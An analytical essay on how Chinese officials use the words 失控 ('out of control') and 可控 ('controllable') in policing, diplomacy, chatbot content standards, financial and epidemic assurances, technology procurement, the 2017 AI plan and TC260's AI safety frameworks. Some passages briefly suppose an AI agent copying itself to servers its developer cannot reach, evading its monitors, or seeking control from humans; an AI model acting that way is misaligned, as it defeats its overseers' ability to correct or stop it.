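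Drug control shows what the supervision involves. Drug use in China is an administrative offence, not a crime, but the police register the people they catch. Guangdong's 2015 drug-control regulation makes the police responsible for the 动态管控, "dynamic control", of people who use drugs. *No Exit* (Lin, Sun and Amon, 2022) describes the national database that supports this work. It alerts the police when a registered person uses an identity document, for example to check into a hotel, and officers may then come to question and drug-test the person.

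In September 2020 a neighbourhood office in the city of Quanzhou launched a campaign called "Safe and Caring", which combined help for drug users with surveillance of them. Staff had to find out how many drug users lived in the area, sort them into categories and offer them help. They also had to ensure that people in recovery were 不漏管, "not missed by management".

Offenders who serve their sentences outside prison are under similar supervision. Article 29 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Community Corrections* (2019, English version published by China Daily) allows officials to put an electronic tracker on an offender who leaves the city or county without permission. Under rules the city of Liyang adopted in 2014, staff are at fault if an offender doesn't report by the deadline and they don't promptly organise a search. 失控 is therefore partly a judgement on the official who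 was supposed to be supervising.

In all these cases, control depends mainly on information. The police could easily detain a missing offender if they knew where to go. By contrast, China knew where Tiangong-1 was but couldn't steer it.

### A situation that nobody controls

Chinese diplomats use 局势失控 (jushi shikong), "the situation gets out of control", for wars and international crises. For example, China's February 2023 position paper on the war in Ukraine calls on all parties to prevent the crisis from 进一步恶化甚至失控, officially translated as "deteriorating further or even spiraling out of control". The word 甚至 (shenzhi), "even", marks 失控 as worse than deterioration.

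The Chinese Foreign Ministry doesn't use 失控 in every crisis. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, it called for "no further escalation of the tense situation", in the English text of *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Military Strikes Against Iran* (2026). At its regular press conference on 3 March, it condemned the killing of Iran's leader. Two days later, the spokesperson Mao Ning spoke of avoiding 紧张局势进一步升级、战火进一步外溢, "further escalation of tensions and further spillover of the fighting", in the ministry's bilingual *MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026). Mao could have used 失控 there but chose the milder verbs 升级 (escalate) and 外溢 (spill over).

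In the same exchange, a journalist asked what China had done to help the situation 降温 ("cool down"), which the official English translation gives as "deescalate". Henan's officials use the same word for the cooling of a trending topic.

In diplomatic use, 失控 means that events have gone beyond what any of the parties can stop. The domestic uses imply that some authority has lost control, but nobody was ever in charge of the war in Ukraine as a whole. The harm can also be enormous, as the Ukraine paper's warning against the use of nuclear weapons shows. A Chinese writer who worries about an AI race between countries could use 失控 in this sense without implying that any AI system has disobeyed anyone.

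### Why small disorders get attention

In political writing about events inside China, the controller is nearly always the Party-state, acting through internet offices, police, neighbourhood staff and companies. It controls people or information, and losing control means disorder, even if nobody has been hurt. When an official calls an epidemic 可控 (controllable), the Party-state is still the controller, but it is controlling a virus.

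Party theory helps explain why the authorities take minor cases so seriously. Xi Jinping has said that to 掌控 (zhangkong, "grasp and control") the dominant position in online ideology is to guard the country's sovereignty and political power. Zhang Yu, a Marxism scholar at Tsinghua, quoted the line in 2021. Hong Xiaonan and Zhai Siyu quoted it in 2024, alongside a call to protect political security, with "regime security" at its core. The contest over online ideology is partly with foreign countries. Ren (2012), in *Six Major Challenges that Our Country's Ideological Construction Faces at Present*, lists "the power of network control" among the powers being fought over in the world.

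In ordinary political use, 失控 can therefore describe situations of very different severity, from a neighbourhood office losing track of a drug user to the end of Party rule. Party leaders would presumably regard the end of Party rule as a catastrophe, though not in the sense that AI researchers have in mind.

### Is "AI out of control" about content?

If control in Chinese politics normally means the Party's control of people and information, 人工智能失控 ("AI out of control") might mean AI whose output or social effects the Party can't manage. On this reading, a chatbot that criticises Xi would be a clearer example of 失控 than an AI agent that copies itself to another server.

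The best evidence for this reading is how China regulates chatbots. The national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. The same concerns recur throughout the Henan rules. The standard took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. The first group of eight covers violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power.

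The testing requirements also give political content extra weight. A company's list of forbidden keywords should have at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of those eight risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The company also needs at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each political or discriminatory risk and at least 20 for each of the other risks, such as violations of privacy.

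A separate set of at least 500 questions that the model should answer has to include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so the model can't refuse to discuss politics altogether. The company can suspend service to users who keep entering forbidden content. Much like Weibo, the company is responsible for managing what people read and write.

TC260, which issued the Frameworks, also proposed and administers this standard. So people in the same institution work on both chatbots that say forbidden things and AI that escapes human control, and the two concerns may well influence each other.

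However, the standard's term for bad content is 违法不良信息 (weifa buliang xinxi), "illegal and unhealthy information". Almost the same phrase appears in the internet regulator's 2019 rules on online content, written before chatbots became popular. Regulators therefore didn't need a new word when AI began to produce such content, and none of the standard's 31 risks is called loss of control.

The pass mark also suggests that not every bad answer counts as 失控. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers, before any filtering, must be free of all 31 risks. This makes more sense as a quality threshold, like a factory's permitted defect rate, than as approval of models that go out of control up to a tenth of the time in tests.

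The two problems can also occur separately:

| Case | Does it break the content rules? | Is the AI outside human control? |
|---|---|---|
| A user tricks a chatbot into insulting a revolutionary martyr | Yes | No |
| A person uses AI to write thousands of false posts about a riot | Yes | No |
| An AI agent copies itself to servers that its developer can't reach, and publishes nothing | No | Yes |
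| An AI agent spreads political rumours unprompted and reposts them whenever platforms delete them | Yes | Yes, at least for a while |

The national emergency plan lists AI safety (人工智能安全) among many things for officials to monitor, along with the weather, infectious diseases and unusual financial movements. It doesn't explain what the term covers, so it doesn't settle whether the political reading is right. But it classes cybersecurity and information-security incidents as accidents, in the same category as mining disasters, and not with protests. If officials treat AI incidents similarly, that counts slightly against the political reading.

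On balance, the content reading is weak when the subject of 失控 is an AI system, unless the surrounding text is about public opinion or ideology. It is much stronger when the subject is 舆论 (public opinion) or 社会 (society), even if AI caused the loss of control. A flood of AI-generated rumours could make public opinion 失控 even if every model did exactly what its user asked.

The political uses may have more influence on who is assumed to be the controller. In the domestic cases the state is so obviously in charge that drafters rarely need to explain why, and an official who writes about keeping AI under human control may assume that the state will exercise that control for everyone. The policing use also shows that 失控 can describe something that hides from the people watching it. In that respect, an AI system that evades its monitors is more like a missing offender than a burning battery, though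 the stakes are far smaller with the offender.

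## "Controllable" as an official assurance about financial and epidemic risk

Chinese officials seldom describe anything they are responsible for as 失控 (out of control), and when something goes wrong they are much more likely to tell the public that it is 可控 (controllable). The standard phrase, most common in finance, is 风险总体可控 (fengxian zongti kekong), "risks are generally controllable".

Vice-Premier Liu He, who then oversaw economic policy, called the risks in the property market generally controllable in October 2021, when a giant property company was failing. According to a summary of his remarks in Mizuho Bank's China newsletter of 27 October 2021, he said that "individual problems" had appeared in the market, but that reasonable demand for funds was being met and the market's healthy development had not changed.

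### An admission, a claim and an instruction

Liu was performing several speech acts (utterances that do something, such as promising or apologizing) at once. He admitted that there was a problem, since officials have no reason to announce that a healthy company's risks are controllable. He also claimed that the authorities could contain it. A bank manager who had stopped lending to builders would probably have heard the remark about funds as an instruction to start again, even though it sounds like a description.

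By adding 总体 (zongti), "generally" or "on the whole", an official can call a risk controllable without vouching for every part of the system. In late 2021 the central bank rated 316 of China's roughly 4,400 banks and other lenders as high-risk, but those 316 held only about 1% of the assets. An official could truthfully call this situation 总体可控, even though people with savings in one of the 316 had reason to worry.

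In finance, an assurance can also help make itself true. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 yuan. It has 20 yuan in cash and 80 yuan in sound loans, which would fetch only 40 yuan if sold today. If few depositors withdraw, borrowers repay the loans on time and everyone gets their money. If all the depositors withdraw today, the bank can raise only 60 yuan and it fails. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that both outcomes are possible for the same bank with the same loans. A central banker who keeps depositors calm can therefore help prevent the failure, even if he is privately worried.

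### The limit that officials must hold

A related Party phrase is 守住不发生系统性风险的底线 (shouzhu bu fasheng xitongxing fengxian de dixian), "hold the bottom line of no systemic risk". A risk is systemic if one failure could spread through the financial system and damage the whole economy. The verb 守住, "hold" or "defend", makes the phrase an order. Officials who repeat it are calling for a systemic crisis to be prevented rather than predicting that one will never happen, since the order would be pointless if they thought a crisis was impossible.

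The two phrases fit together. If the worst outcome is a systemic crisis, a financial risk is 可控 as long as the authorities can keep it from becoming one. The risk can still be 可控 if a company goes bankrupt or a few thousand flats are left unfinished.

### Evergrande in October 2021

Evergrande was China's second-largest property developer. According to Global Times' *Evergrande spillover risks 'controllable'* (2021), it had more than 2 trillion yuan (about $310 billion) in assets, some 60% of them development projects, held through more than 1,000 subsidiaries. It owed about $300 billion, and in September 2021 it missed interest payments on its dollar bonds.

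On Friday 15 October 2021, Zou Lan, head of financial markets at the central bank, answered a question about Evergrande at a press briefing. The Japan Times (2021) called the answer a rare official comment on the crisis, and Xinhua's banking weekly of 18 October 2021 gives the Chinese wording. Zou blamed Evergrande for managing itself badly and expanding blindly until the risk finally "erupted" (爆发, baofa). Zou concluded that the spillover to the financial sector was on the whole "controllable" (可控), because less than a third of Evergrande's liabilities were financial, its creditors were dispersed, and no single financial institution was heavily exposed.

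Zou applied 可控 only to the effect on banks and other lenders, not to Evergrande's debts, which had plainly got out of hand. Two days later the central bank's governor, Yi Gang, was less careful, expressing confidence that the risks from Evergrande itself were controllable and that systemic risk could be avoided (Caixin, *Central Bank Chief Says Evergrande Risks Are Controllable*, 2021).

Zou's figures also show who would lose money. If the financial sector was owed a third of $300 billion, about $200 billion was owed to others, mainly builders, suppliers and families who had paid for homes that had not yet been built. The banks were fairly safe partly because so much of the loss would fall on these other creditors.

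Zou went on to say that government departments and local authorities were pressing Evergrande to sell assets and restart construction, and that financial institutions would help to fund the restart. Zou also discussed the banks, which had all cut back their lending to developers at the same time. Some had misunderstood a trial scheme that capped the borrowing of 30 large developers. They thought it banned new development loans to the most indebted firms, but it only stopped those firms from increasing their total debt. Regulators had called the main banks to a meeting in late September to correct this. So the spillover was controllable partly because officials were acting to stop banks from overreacting.

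Investors were pleased with the briefing. In a note to clients dated 16 October 2021, two Chinese bank analysts called it a second 定心丸 (dingxinwan), a "pill to settle the heart", and recommended bank shares. According to a comment carried in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Risks in real estate market controllable, pilot property tax launched in five regions*, the repeated assurances were a sign that the most stressful part of the crisis was over.

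### How well the assurance held

The rating agency Fitch declared Evergrande in default in December 2021. A Hong Kong court ordered the company's liquidation on 29 January 2024, and the Hong Kong stock exchange delisted it on 25 August 2025. By then creditors had filed claims of about $45 billion with the liquidators, who had sold about $255 million of assets, a little over half a cent for each dollar claimed.

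Zou's narrow claim has nevertheless held up fairly well. No large Chinese bank collapsed, and there was no worldwide panic like the one after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. But the state had to intervene, for example by arranging special loans to finish stalled housing projects. "Controllable" never meant that the problem would go away on its own. A sceptic would add that Chinese banks have extended many weak property loans instead of writing them off, so some losses may still be to come.

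Zou's other claim, that Evergrande was 个别现象 (gebie xianxiang), "an isolated case", was wrong. A smaller developer, Fantasia, had defaulted on 4 October, eleven days before the briefing. Country Garden, once bigger than Evergrande by sales, defaulted in 2023. In the summer of 2022, buyers at more than 300 unfinished projects threatened to stop paying their mortgages. Sales of new property fell from about 18 trillion yuan in 2021 to less than 10 trillion in 2024.

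Zou's sentence about spillover was about the banking system, not families still paying for unfinished flats. It made little difference to them that the risk had stayed out of the banks.

### A newer assurance about government debt

Officials have kept using the word. In September 2025 the finance minister, Lan Fo'an, said China's total government debt was 92.6 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, or 68.7% of GDP. He called this level reasonable, said the debt was matched by many good assets, and described the risk as 可控.

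The 92.6 trillion includes 10.5 trillion of "hidden" debt that local governments had taken on outside their official budgets. It leaves out most of the borrowing by companies that local governments set up to pay for roads, land and other projects. The International Monetary Fund uses a broader measure that counts much of this borrowing, and its estimate is well over 100% of GDP. Whether the debt is 可控 depends partly on which of these debts the state would end up paying.

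As with Evergrande, the government was already working to make the assurance true. In November 2024 it had announced a 10 trillion yuan programme to replace local governments' hidden debts with official bonds, which carry lower interest and fall due later. This makes a crisis less likely, though the local governments still owe the money.

### Wuhan in January 2020

The best-known case where the word proved wrong was a medical one, involving the phrase 可防可控 (kefang kekong), "preventable and controllable". The phrase comes from 防控 (fangkong), "prevention and control", the ordinary term for what health authorities do in an epidemic. An official who calls an outbreak 可防可控 is therefore saying, more or less, that the health authorities can do their job. Financial regulators also use 防控. The central bank's monetary policy report for the third quarter of 2021 lists the effective 防控 of financial risks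 among the bank's achievements.

Two statements are often confused. The earlier one came from Wang Guangfa, a lung specialist at Peking University First Hospital whom the National Health Commission had sent to Wuhan. *Chinese expert who came down with Wuhan coronavirus after saying it was controllable* (Yan, 2020) dates it to about two weeks before 22 January. The Peking University Health Science Center records that Wang was in Wuhan from 8 to 16 January, so he probably made the remark around 10 January. Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking site in Taiwan, preserves a message that quotes him as saying 可防可控 ("preventable and controllable"). Wang then caught the virus. After recovering, he defended the remark but conceded that stronger measures might be necessary.

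The other statement, on 19 January, has more authority because it came from the National Health Commission, the country's health ministry. The blog post *China: National Health Commission Statement on Novel Coronavirus* (2020) contains a full translation. The Commission said experts had judged the epidemic "still preventable and controllable". It immediately admitted that nobody had found the source of the virus or fully understood how it spread, and that its mutations needed close watching. It ended by listing tasks such as tracing the virus and keeping staff on duty over the Spring Festival holiday.

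Like Liu's and Zou's remarks, this combines an admission, a claim and a set of instructions. But the admission was much more damaging here, because how the virus spread determined whether anyone could control it.

Events moved quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* records what happened just before and after the Commission's statement:

- **15 January**: Wuhan's health commission says that it can't rule out limited transmission between people, but that the risk of sustained transmission is low.
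- **18 January**: More than 40,000 households in one Wuhan neighbourhood hold their annual potluck banquet. The mayor later explains that the decision to go ahead rested on the judgment that transmission between people was limited.
- **20 January**: Wuhan's case count rises by 136 in a day, to 198. Zhong Nanshan, who leads the Commission's new expert team, confirms that the virus passes from person to person.
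- **23 January**: At 2 a.m. the city announces that public transport will stop at 10 a.m. and that residents must not leave without special reasons.

The lockdown began four days after the Commission's assurance. Even Zhong's announcement included some reassurance. Wang Xiaodong (2020), in *Expert*, reports that Zhong predicted the outbreak would not grow to the scale of SARS, an earlier coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002–2003. By 11 March the new virus had killed 3,158 people in China alone.

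### Was the virus controllable?

Epidemiologists can define a controllable outbreak fairly exactly, as one in which some set of measures can bring R, the average number of people each patient infects, below 1 and keep it there. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while R is below 1. Many early estimates for Wuhan put R between 2 and 3 before any measures. If R was 2.5, the authorities had to prevent more than 60% of infections, because preventing exactly 60% would leave R at 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.

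China could achieve that by confining tens of millions of people to their homes, but not by isolating known patients and disinfecting markets. According to Dyer's *Covid-19* (2020), China reported 20 new cases on 10 March. So the Commission's experts were wrong if they meant that ordinary measures would be enough, but right, at least about China in the following months, if they meant that some measure would work. The definition of "controllable" in control theory has the same problem, because it puts no limit on how large an input the operator may need.

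Very few people who heard officials call the virus 可防可控 ("preventable and controllable") on 19 January can have imagined that this was compatible with closing a city of 11 million. Two days after the lockdown began, Wang Xiaoyu's *Q&A* (2020) carried an interview with Zeng Guang, a member of the Commission's expert panel. Asked whether the decision had come too late, Zeng answered that locking down a city involves many considerations beyond public health. That was a reasonable answer, but officials had not mentioned the sacrifices that control might require when they were calling the virus controllable.

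The assurance also rested on bad information. According to Dyer, provincial and city authorities at first hid the full facts from Beijing because they feared it would cancel a long-awaited political conference. Hospital directors concealed infections among their staff, so the visiting experts could not show that the virus was passing between people. The Congressional Research Service's chronology fits this account. Wuhan's health commission issued no updates while the city's annual congress was meeting, and reported no new infections during the provincial congress that followed.

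The assurance has a general weakness as an instruction. If officials in Beijing announce that a problem is controllable, local officials have a reason to control it, but they also have a reason to report that they have controlled it, which is much easier than controlling it.

An assurance can make a bank safer, because depositors who believe it leave their money there. Confidence also could not help in Wuhan in this way, since people who believed that the virus barely spread went to a banquet, where they could catch it.

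Politicians give this kind of assurance in English too. On 22 January 2020, the day before Wuhan went into lockdown, Donald Trump said on American television that the United States had the virus "totally under control", which few people would treat as a technical finding about American public health. The interview is listed by the University of Alabama's *Museum of America in the Pandemic Year, 2020*.

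### Aim, description or reassurance

In a text about AI, 可控 can be an aim (make this controllable), a description (this is controllable, and here is how we know) or a reassurance (don't worry, this is controllable). The reader first needs to work out which is meant, and the surrounding words usually show this.

| Use | Typical wording | Example | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | 确保 (quebao, "ensure"), 提高 (tigao, "improve"), "must" | "Ensure that the reactor is controllable" | The writer thinks it isn't true yet, or might stop being true |
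| Description | A named controller and a test | "The operator can stop every pump within two seconds" | Somebody could check it |
| Reassurance | 总体 ("generally"), 仍 (reng, "still"), often after "but" | Liu on property; the Health Commission on the virus | There is a problem, and the speaker wants people to stay calm |

In October 2021, the central bank used 可控 both to reassure the public and to state an aim, within days of each other. While Zou and Yi were assuring the public about Evergrande, the bank and four other agencies issued guidance on open-source software in finance. Xinhua's banking weekly of 25 October explains that the guidance should help financial institutions improve their 自主可控 (zizhu kekong), their ability to control the technology independently. Here 可控 describes a goal and does not imply that the institutions already had full control of their software.

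The English word "remain" can appear in a reassurance ("the risks remain controllable") or an aim ("AI must remain controllable"), and a translator may have used it for either 仍 ("still") or 保持 (baochi, "keep"). The verb that introduces the phrase is a better guide. For instance, the Chinese formula for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" often follows "ensure", which makes it an aim.

Some passages combine description with reassurance. An accountant could check Zou's statement that less than a third of Evergrande's liabilities were financial. The conclusion that the spillover was controllable was a reassurance, and its accuracy depended on how other developers, banks and buyers would behave over the next few years.

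If a Chinese official announced that the risks of AI were 总体可控 ("controllable overall"), this would be weak evidence that anyone had studied the worst case. On 19 January 2020, the Health Commission called the epidemic controllable while admitting that it did not fully understand how the virus spread. The announcement would be equally weak evidence that the official thought the worst case impossible. Chinese financial officials see no contradiction between calling risks controllable and ordering one another to prevent a systemic crisis.

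Calling AI risk "controllable" would also do less to make it so than the same assurance does in banking. Calm investors might keep an AI company solvent, but public calm will not stop an AI system from deleting a database. In this respect AI is more like the virus than the bank, and the useful follow-up questions are the ones that officials in Wuhan could not answer: what measures would control the risk, how much they would cost, and whether the people reporting to their superiors have a reason to hide bad news.

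## "Secure and controllable" technology and the question of who controls

In September 2014 China's banking regulator and three other agencies told banks that at least 75% of their information technology had to be 安全可控 (anquan kekong), "secure and controllable", by the end of 2019. Chinese banks ran their most important systems on American products such as IBM servers and Oracle databases. Their vendors concluded that "controllable" meant "Chinese-made", which Chinese officials denied. The dispute couldn't be settled from the word 可控 alone, because it doesn't specify who is in control. China's first national plan for AI leaves the same question open.

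### What the bank rules asked for

The accounting firm KPMG explained the rules to banks in KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), and the Chinese edition gives the official definition. Technology is 安全可控 if it meets a bank's information-security needs and if three kinds of risk are 可控 (controllable):

1. Technology risk, which a bank can't control if it has no way to find and monitor problems in the products it uses.
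2. Outsourcing risk, for example that a bank loses its technical skills to a contractor or that the contractor leaks data.
3. Supply-chain risk, meaning that a bank can't get repairs or upgrades because supplies stop or the owner of the intellectual property won't allow them.

The bank is the controller here. If its database crashes and nobody outside the manufacturer can read the code, the bank has a controllability problem, whether or not the manufacturer is Chinese.

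More detailed guidelines, issued in December 2014, divided bank technology into 68 subcategories, each with its own requirements. Banks had to raise their share of controllable technology by at least 15 percentage points a year and spend at least 5% of their technology budgets on related research. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015) also lists a requirement to file source code, the human-readable text of a program.

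Schaub (2015), a lawyer advising foreign companies, wrote that the guidelines had panicked banks and suppliers. Many foreign firms saw the guidelines as a step towards shutting them out of the Chinese market. According to a trade-law bulletin from Taiwan's National Chengchi University, the United States argued at the World Trade Organization on 26 March 2015 that the rules amounted to a local content requirement, an obligation to buy domestic goods.

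The regulator had already tried to ease concerns, explaining on 12 February that banks did not necessarily have to consider a product's nationality. KPMG advised that foreign suppliers could qualify by sharing core technology or developing it jointly with Chinese firms. It also described banks replacing closed mainframe computers with clusters of x86 servers. The x86 chip design is American, so this kind of controllability didn't require Chinese chips.

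But the companies had evidence too. The regulator asked banks to report which countries their equipment manufacturers came from, which suggests that nationality mattered. KPMG itself described the policy as a way of bringing domestic technology into banking. Chen, Han and Zhang, lawyers at a Chinese firm, reported a dispute over whether independent control meant localisation. They thought it didn't have to mean that, but noted that the guidelines had not identified the criteria.

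Although the wording of the rules applied equally to all suppliers, as officials argued, the companies had the better case on the rules' likely effect. Mandatory disclosure would mainly hurt the suppliers with the most valuable secrets, and in Chinese banking those were largely American.

The regulators suspended the December guidelines in a notice dated 13 April 2015. Three days later, Zhao Zeliang, head of network security at the Cyberspace Administration, told foreign trade groups that parts of the guidelines were inconsistent with China's national principles, according to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*. USITO represents American technology companies in China.

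Foreign protests were probably only part of the reason for the suspension. The notice mentioned suggestions from financial institutions, and The Star's *China suspends bank-technology rules that sparked backlash* (2015) reports that analysts saw Chinese banks, which would have had to replace working systems, as important opponents of the rules.

Foreign companies kept pressing the regulators as they revised the text. In September 2015, 18 business associations submitted SIFMA's *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases* (2015). They pointed out that a bank usually can't hand over a supplier's source code without the owner's permission, and might be sued if it did. They also argued that fixed technical requirements would soon be out of date, because attackers adapt faster than regulators.

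### From "controllable" to "trustworthy"

China's legislature used both "controllable" and "trustworthy" in the next two years. Article 25 of the National Security Law, from July 2015, sets the goal of making core network technology, critical infrastructure and important data 安全可控. Article 16 of the Cybersecurity Law, passed on 7 November 2016, instead requires governments to promote network products and services that are 安全可信 (anquan kexin), "secure and trustworthy".

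Officials kept using the older word despite this apparent concession to foreign companies. In December 2016 Zhao was still calling for a "secure and controllable" internet, as Insurance Journal (2016) reported. The trial rules for reviewing network products, which took effect on the same day as the law, 1 June 2017, required reviewers to examine a product's 可控性 (controllability), including matters such as a supplier's access to its customers' data.

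According to USITO's *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law*, Zhao treated "secure and trustworthy" and "indigenous and controllable" as equivalent. He said such requirements applied only to products for critical infrastructure that might affect national security, and that they were not trade barriers.

In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration explained what these phrases had in common. They meant at least that:

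- users control their own data, so a supplier must not use its position to take it;
- users control their own systems, so a supplier must not illegally operate or manipulate them from a distance;
- users keep their freedom to choose, so a supplier must not exploit their dependence by blocking rival products or withdrawing reasonable support to force an upgrade.

The second point would have been familiar to many Chinese computer users. In October 2008 Microsoft's anti-piracy software began turning the desktop background black once an hour on computers in China with pirated copies of Windows, even though the users owned the computers. Officials had a more serious example in Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. USITO's *Zhao Zeliang's Thoughts on Cybersecurity Review Regime* describes Zhao citing Snowden as proof that countries with a technological lead can use their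 products to collect other people's data. Zhao also insisted that China's security reviews treated all countries and companies equally.

The 2014 definition already made the bank the controller, which I think is evidence that officials did not invent the user-centred explanation to placate foreigners.

Even so, the user's control and China's control are hard to separate. A Chinese bank that runs on American servers may have read all their code and trained its own engineers to repair them, but it still can't control whether the US government lets the manufacturer send spare parts. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers for about three months, and ZTE had to halt most of its business. China's 2020 rules for cybersecurity reviews required reviewers to consider whether politics, diplomacy or trade could interrupt a product's supply. This test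 applies to every supplier, but Chinese suppliers will usually pass it more easily.

### Whose independence?

The related phrase 自主可控 (zizhu kekong), "independently controllable", suggests domestic production more strongly. 自主 literally means being one's own master, and translators have to decide who the master is. In KPMG's English version of the bank policy's aims, important systems should be "independently controlled by the organisation", meaning the bank. USITO translates 自主 as "indigenous", which makes China the master.

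USITO's translation often fits better. Macau Daily Times quotes foreign trade groups objecting to official calls for "indigenous and controllable substitution plans". The word "substitution" is hard to explain if the policy is only about how well a bank understands its computers. In written testimony to a US congressional commission, Webster recalls that Chinese media called a group of American companies the "eight guardian warriors" because of their deep presence in China's networks. Security-minded analysts and officials described "secure and controllable" systems as the alternative.

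The opposite of 自主可控 is 受制于人 (shou zhi yu ren), roughly "at the mercy of others". Its 制 is also the second character of 控制 (control). Brookings (2021) quotes Xi Jinping's warning that "the control of core technology by others is our biggest hidden danger". The worry predates Xi's leadership. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025) quotes a 2006 State Council plan's statement that, in key areas, "real core technologies cannot be bought".

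However, Xi allowed that imported technology could be 安全可控. In the April 2016 speech that contains his warning, he said that China needed to work out which technologies it could import as long as they were 安全可控, and which it had to develop itself. If the term always meant "Chinese-made", as foreign companies translated it, no import could qualify.

### Four possible controllers

The adjective 可控 can imply at least four different controllers. The examples in the table are short sentences of the kind that Chinese writers use.

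| Controller | Example | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 用户对系统可控。 "Users can control their systems." | A supplier reads a bank's data through a back door |
| The Chinese supplier | 芯片自主可控。 "The chips are independently controllable." | A foreign government stops deliveries |
| The state | 行业发展可控。 "The industry's development is under control." | Companies release products faster than regulators can assess them |
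| Humanity | 超级智能可控吗? "Is superintelligence controllable?" | An AI system acts against everyone's wishes and nobody can stop it |

One kind of control doesn't guarantee another. A Chinese bank that downloads an American AI model and runs it on its own computers can inspect it and switch it off, though no Chinese supplier made it. If the bank instead uses a Chinese model through the developer's website, the supplier is Chinese but the bank has less control, because the developer can change the model at any time. The state can gain control while the user loses it, for instance by requiring a back door. An AI system built entirely in China, from Chinese chips and by a licensed company, could escape human control just as an American one could.

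可控 can imply different controllers within one document. In June 2026 the National Financial Regulatory Administration, the banking regulator's successor, issued guidance on AI in banks and insurance companies. One of its four principles is 自主可控, which covers developing key hardware and software independently. The term appears again in the items on computing power and supply chains. The guidance also makes 风险可控 (fengxian kekong), "controllable risk", a condition for using generative AI, and here the controller is the bank or insurer.

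The regulator covered human control of the machine in a separate item, which doesn't use the word 可控. For high-risk uses, it requires institutions to arrange for people to supervise the AI and intervene, define the conditions for an emergency shutdown, and have a backup system or a manual process ready. Another item lists dangers from AI agents, ending with 运行失控 (yunxing shikong), "running out of control", after data leaks and the misuse of tools. A reader who searches the guidance for 可控 will find the passages on the supply chain but miss the one on emergency shutdown.

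The same happened in an earlier AI text, a 2018 white paper on AI security from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank. In DigiChina's English translation, *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), it calls for "secure and controllable development" of sensors, chips and basic algorithms to end a foreign "stranglehold", so the control at issue is the supplier's. Later it calls for the government to keep the impact of new technology on industry and society within a "controllable range", which refers to control by the state.

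### The 2017 AI plan

China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, aiming to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) places the plan at the start of a "Go-Go Era" in which the government concentrated on rapid development. But under the plan, officials were also to 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展, "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI".

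The Economist's *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026) reports that Xi said in 2017 that AI must always be "controllable", which it interprets as "produced domestically under the authority of the government". It gives no source for the remark. If the remark comes from the plan, the words are the State Council's, though Xi himself used almost the same formula in October 2018.

The Economist's gloss makes one claim about where AI comes from and another about who has authority over it. The plan's text supports the claim about authority much better.

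The plan does discuss supply. It says that China lacks major original results and lags behind developed countries in core algorithms, high-end chips, key equipment and software. Its proposed remedies include research programmes, training and support for Chinese companies. The State Council could have used "controllable" in these passages to mean domestic production, but it used the word in two other places instead.

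The first is the sentence quoted above, which ends a paragraph on the uncertainties of AI. AI might change the structure of employment, challenge law and social ethics, violate privacy and upset the norms of international relations. According to the paragraph, the effects on government, economic security and social stability will be far-reaching. Making more chips in China would do little about most of these problems, since a Chinese AI system could put people out of work just as an American one could.

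The second is in a section on supervising and assessing AI, which says officials should pay attention to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and keep the development of AI 在安全可控范围内 (zai anquan kekong fanwei nei), "within a safe and controllable range". The verb used with this phrase is 规制 (guizhi), "regulate", so the state is clearly the controller.

The grammar of the first formula fits this reading, because 可控 modifies 发展 (fazhan), "development". Strictly speaking, the government wants to control how AI develops, and only indirectly how any particular system behaves. English summaries that shorten the formula to "controllable AI" lose this distinction.

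The Economist's reading has some support. Officials and companies had spent three years arguing about 可控 in procurement, and some of them probably read the plan with imported chips in mind. Xi also used the word in its supply sense in December 2017, the same year as the plan, when he told the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, that China should build a 自主可控 industrial chain for big data. "Produced domestically" would be a reasonable gloss on his phrase, but he was talking about big data, and the phrase includes 自主, which the AI plan's formula lacks.

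Parts of the plan also concern how AI systems behave. It calls for tests of their complexity, riskiness, uncertainty and explainability, an ethical framework for cooperation between humans and machines, and ways to handle emergencies in complex situations. Engineers could use such tests on a delivery robot that knocks people over or on an AI system that deceives its developers. But the plan doesn't describe AI systems that deceive their developers, so a reader who takes 可控 as a warning about them is adding that meaning to the text.

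## Loss of control in China's AI Safety Governance Frameworks, Chinese and English compared

The 2017 plan calls for AI to be controllable but doesn't describe an AI system that people couldn't control. In 2024 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published the first of its three AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which has a short paragraph about such a system, a future AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from humans.

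TC260 published version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Each has an official English version, so readers can see how TC260 itself translates 失控 (out of control) and 可控 (controllable). They can also test the suspicion that the warnings about runaway AI are meant to impress foreigners.

### Who wrote them, and what force they have

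The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw the work, but many other organisations took part. China's computer emergency response centre and TC260 released version 2.0 together. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists research labs, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei among that version's contributors. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's Data and Technology Support Centre, and mentions companies and institutes without naming them.

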